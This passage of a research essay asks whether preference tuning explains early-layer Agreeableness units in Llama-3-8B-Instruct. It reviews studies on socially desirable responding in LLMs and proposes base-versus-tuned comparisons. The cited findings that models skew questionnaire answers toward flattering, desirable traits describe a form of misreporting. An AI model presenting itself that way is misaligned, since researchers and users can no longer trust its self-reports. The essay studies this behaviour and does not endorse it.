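Other social effects of tuning also vary between models. In *Whose Norms?* (2026), tuning made Llama, and to a lesser extent Qwen, more willing to put personal preferences above cultural norms, but it made DeepSeek and Mistral more likely to follow the norms.

### Models favour the desirable end of every trait

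Earlier work found that chat models describe themselves favourably. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, gave models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire in batches of different sizes. When GPT-4 saw 20 questions at once instead of one, its scores moved towards the socially desirable end of all five traits, by an average of 1.2 standard deviations of human scores. Given five questions, it recognised a personality test more than 90% of the time.

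The shift was about as large when the researchers paraphrased the items. It roughly halved when they reversed all the items by adding negations, so a habit of agreeing with statements can't explain all of it. Llama 3 shifted by 0.98 standard deviations between one question and ten. Llama 2 shifted by only 0.18, even though Meta had trained its chat version on human preferences too, so preference training alone doesn't guarantee a large shift. Salecha and colleagues left the role of preference training to future research.

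Newer models behave similarly when told to make a good impression. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic answer questionnaires as 50 invented personalities. The models filled in each questionnaire twice, once when told to be honest and once when told to make the best possible impression. With ordinary rating scales, the second instruction shifted the answers towards the desirable end in all 45 combinations of model and trait.

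The researchers then had the models choose between paired statements that described different traits but were about equally desirable. Only four of the 45 shifts remained statistically significant. The paired version collects half as many answers, which makes shifts harder to detect, but the shifts were also much smaller for most models. This suggests that the models had mostly been choosing desirable answers in general, with no special preference for Agreeableness.

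*Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) found a similar tendency outside personality tests. When three models simulated respondents to a US election survey, they favoured socially desirable answers more than the real respondents did. The paper mentions instruction tuning as one possible reason for differences between the models.

### The traits that change most have few early units

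If rewards for cooperative answers explained where units appear, the traits that tuning affects most should have the most units in the early layers. The table compares the regression coefficients for tuning, GPT-4's shifts when it was given 20 questions instead of one, and what Harada and Hamada report about the earliest layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Trait | Coefficient for tuning | GPT-4's shift, in human standard deviations | Units in the earliest layers |
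|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 1.48 | +1.40 | Scarce |
| Conscientiousness | −0.61 (not significant) | +1.42 | Not described |
| Extraversion | −0.12 (not significant) | +0.89 | Not described |
| Agreeableness | 0.74 | +1.20 | Plentiful |
| Neuroticism | −1.20 | −1.11 | Scarce |

Openness and Neuroticism have larger coefficients than Agreeableness, yet they are the two traits with few early units. In GPT-4's answers, the shift for Agreeableness is exactly average. But GPT-4 already scored higher on Agreeableness than on any other trait when given one question at a time, which left less room for a further rise.

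A defender of the reward explanation could reply that tuning may affect different traits in different layers. For example, it might make a model sound more curious by changing only the late layers, but need to change the early ones to make it sound kinder. If so, Agreeableness would appear early because of some other property, such as being easy to recognise from a few words, and not because of the size of the reward.

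### Rewarding kindness and recognising unkindness

Another problem with the second premise is that Harada and Hamada's scoring favours units that respond to both kind and unkind statements. Rewards favour only the kind pole of the trait, so they seem more likely to strengthen units that respond only to kind statements.

Deng and colleagues compared the two poles directly, so they were better placed to find such units, and most of the units they found were in the deeper layers. Their method could miss units that only help the model process a prompt, but their results don't support the idea that rewarding kindness mainly affects the early layers.

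The best defence of the reward explanation is that a model trained to be kind must recognise hostility in order to stay calm with an angry user or refuse to write a cruel message. Training on such conversations could strengthen units that respond to how people treat each other, whether well or badly. This would fit the kind of unit that Harada and Hamada found.

In a survey experiment with short descriptions of people, *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) found that tuned models often favoured marginalised groups, whereas human respondents mostly showed the expected negative biases. The paper hypothesises that the models react to keywords such as "trans", which they saw often in post-training and learned not to respond to negatively. A model needs few layers to detect a keyword, so this kind of training could plausibly create or strengthen early units. However, the Agreeableness items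 contain few sensitive words of this kind.

Some evidence also suggests that tuned models are worse at identifying the undesirable pole. In *PACIFIC* (2026), a model had to infer users' Big Five traits from their stated preferences. It identified every high pole correctly but only 0–40% of the low ones, which the paper attributes to reinforcement learning from human feedback. If training had mainly made models better at recognising undesirable traits, we would expect better results for the low poles. But the model did much better when it judged abstract answer choices instead of users, so it may recognise a low pole but avoid attributing it to a person.

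### Why would the early layers change?

The usual mathematical description of preference training says nothing about layers. Christian and colleagues give the model that the training approximates as:

π(y|x) = (1/Z) × π₀(y|x) × exp(β × r(x, y))

Here π₀(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x before preference training, and π(y|x) is the probability afterwards. The reward is r, β sets how strongly the reward changes the probabilities, and Z makes them add up to 1.

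Suppose a model gives a warm answer 20% of the time and a curt one 80% of the time. If the exponential term is 8 for the warm answer and 1 for the curt one, multiplying each probability by its term gives 1.6 and 0.8. Dividing by their sum raises the warm answer's probability to 1.6/2.4, or 67%. Training could produce this shift by changing only units in the last few layers that promote friendly words, or it could change how the model reads the prompt. The formula is equally consistent with both.

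The third premise therefore needs its own evidence, and the available evidence is against it. Supervised fine-tuning changes the upper layers most, and Moskvoretskii and colleagues found usable directions for traits such as impoliteness very early in pretraining. Neither result rules out a special effect of preference training on Agreeableness units in the early layers, but it seems more likely that those units predate tuning.

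### Five other explanations

Agreeableness might appear earliest because most of its items contain the word "others", which a unit might be able to detect within a layer or two. This explanation doesn't fit perfectly. Extraversion items share the least wording, so Extraversion should have the fewest early units, but Harada and Hamada single out Negative Emotionality and Open-Mindedness instead.

Features found with sparse autoencoders provide some evidence on rewording. In *From Representations to Behaviors*, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) compare the five trait features from their earlier paper, *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, on original and reworded sentences. In the original 500 pairs, the Agreeableness feature was active in 157 more high-pole than low-pole sentences, and after rewording the difference was 160. The difference fell from 274 to 151 for Neuroticism and from 132 to 95 for Openness.

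The Agreeableness feature therefore seems to depend little on the exact wording, though the rewording keeps some typical words. It is also in layer 9, so it may not resemble units in the first layers. In a separate check, psychologists judged 138 of 723 candidate features to be valid. Plotting all 138 by trait and layer would show the order of the traits much better than one example for each.

Agreeableness may appear earliest because its statements, such as those about soft hearts and rudeness, are emotionally charged, and emotional tone may be easy to detect in early layers. But Negative Emotionality items are about anxiety, sadness and mood swings, so that trait should also have many early units if tone is the reason. This explanation holds only if the units respond specifically to warmth or coldness towards other people, which is close to Agreeableness itself.

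Some of the trait names that Harada and Hamada list in their prompt may be easier to match to a statement than others. The two traits with few early units have compound names in the BFI-2, "Negative Emotionality" and "Open-Mindedness". If the prompt used these names, the model may have needed more layers to combine their parts before matching them to a statement. Replacing them with "Neuroticism" and "Openness" would be an easy test.

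Agreeableness could have the most units in the early layers by chance, since a random order would put it first one time in five. A different result would also have been easy to explain. If Conscientiousness had come first, one could have said that tuning rewards careful answers, and if Negative Emotionality had, that tuning teaches models to respond to distress.

Pretraining text could explain why agreeableness appears earliest. Novels, advice columns and online arguments are full of people treating each other well or badly, so recognising this behaviour early would probably help a base model predict the text. This explanation fits the differences that Christian and colleagues traced to pretraining, though those differences concern which words a model prefers, not which statements it recognises.

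The explanations make different predictions for a base model and for items rewritten without the usual words:

| Explanation | Base version of the same model | Reworded items |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for cooperative answers | Few early Agreeableness units | Early units still respond, unless the reward acts on keywords |
| Social words | Many early units | Most stop responding |
| Emotional tone | Many early units | Still respond if the tone is the same |
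| Trait names in the prompt | Many early units, if the base model also uses the list | Still respond while the names are in the prompt |
| Chance | Similar to the tuned model, because the weights are similar | Most stop responding, and another trait may come first |
| Pretraining text | Many early units | Still respond |

Only the reward explanation predicts that the base model will have few early Agreeableness units. If the base model has as many as the tuned model, that would be strong evidence against the reward explanation, but it wouldn't show which of the other explanations is right. The pattern could still be due to chance. The two models process the same 60 statements in similar ways, so an accidental pattern in one would probably appear in the other.

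### Scoring the same units before and after tuning

The first test needs only the base version of Llama-3-8B and the 60 prompts that Harada and Hamada used. The base model may not follow the instruction to name a trait, but scoring units requires only their activations as the model processes the prompt. Both versions should receive the same text, without chat markers.

Tuning starts from the base model's weights, so researchers can compare each unit before and after tuning. If tuning creates early Agreeableness units, the scores of some early units should rise. If it moves Agreeableness units from later layers to earlier ones, the scores of some later units should also fall.

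The comparison should take account of changes that affect all traits. Let A be the number of early units selective for Agreeableness, and M the average number for the other four traits. The effect specific to Agreeableness is

D = (A after tuning − M after tuning) − (A before tuning − M before tuning)

Suppose the first six layers of the tuned model have 150 Agreeableness units and an average of 50 for the other traits, while the same layers of the base model have 140 and 50. Agreeableness would lead by 100 units in the tuned model, but it would have led by 90 before tuning, so D = 100 − 90 = 10.

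Counting the units that pass a fixed cut-off, set high enough that few pass it when the trait labels are shuffled, would be better than counting the top 1,000 units for each trait, because that total would always be 1,000. Researchers should also recalculate D for many random shuffles, using the same shuffled labels for both models. If shuffled labels often produced a D of 10 or more, the difference would mean little. Repeating everything with reworded items would then help to separate the explanations based on words and chance from the others.

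Researchers could test the effect of each training step by comparing versions of Olmo 3. If the reward explanation is right, D should rise during preference training, or during supervised fine-tuning if the example answers are friendly. It should hardly change during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards correct answers. Moskvoretskii and colleagues have released the code and data from their study of these versions, but the study didn't cover the Big Five or the first few layers.

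A clear rise in D wouldn't prove that the reward caused it, because tuning also exposes the model to many more conversations. To separate these effects, researchers could train two copies of the same model on the same pairs of answers, rewarding the warmer answer in one copy and the colder answer in the other. If only the copy rewarded for warmth gained early Agreeableness units, the reward for cooperation would be the likely cause. If both copies gained them, the cause would more likely be learning to distinguish warm answers from cold ones.
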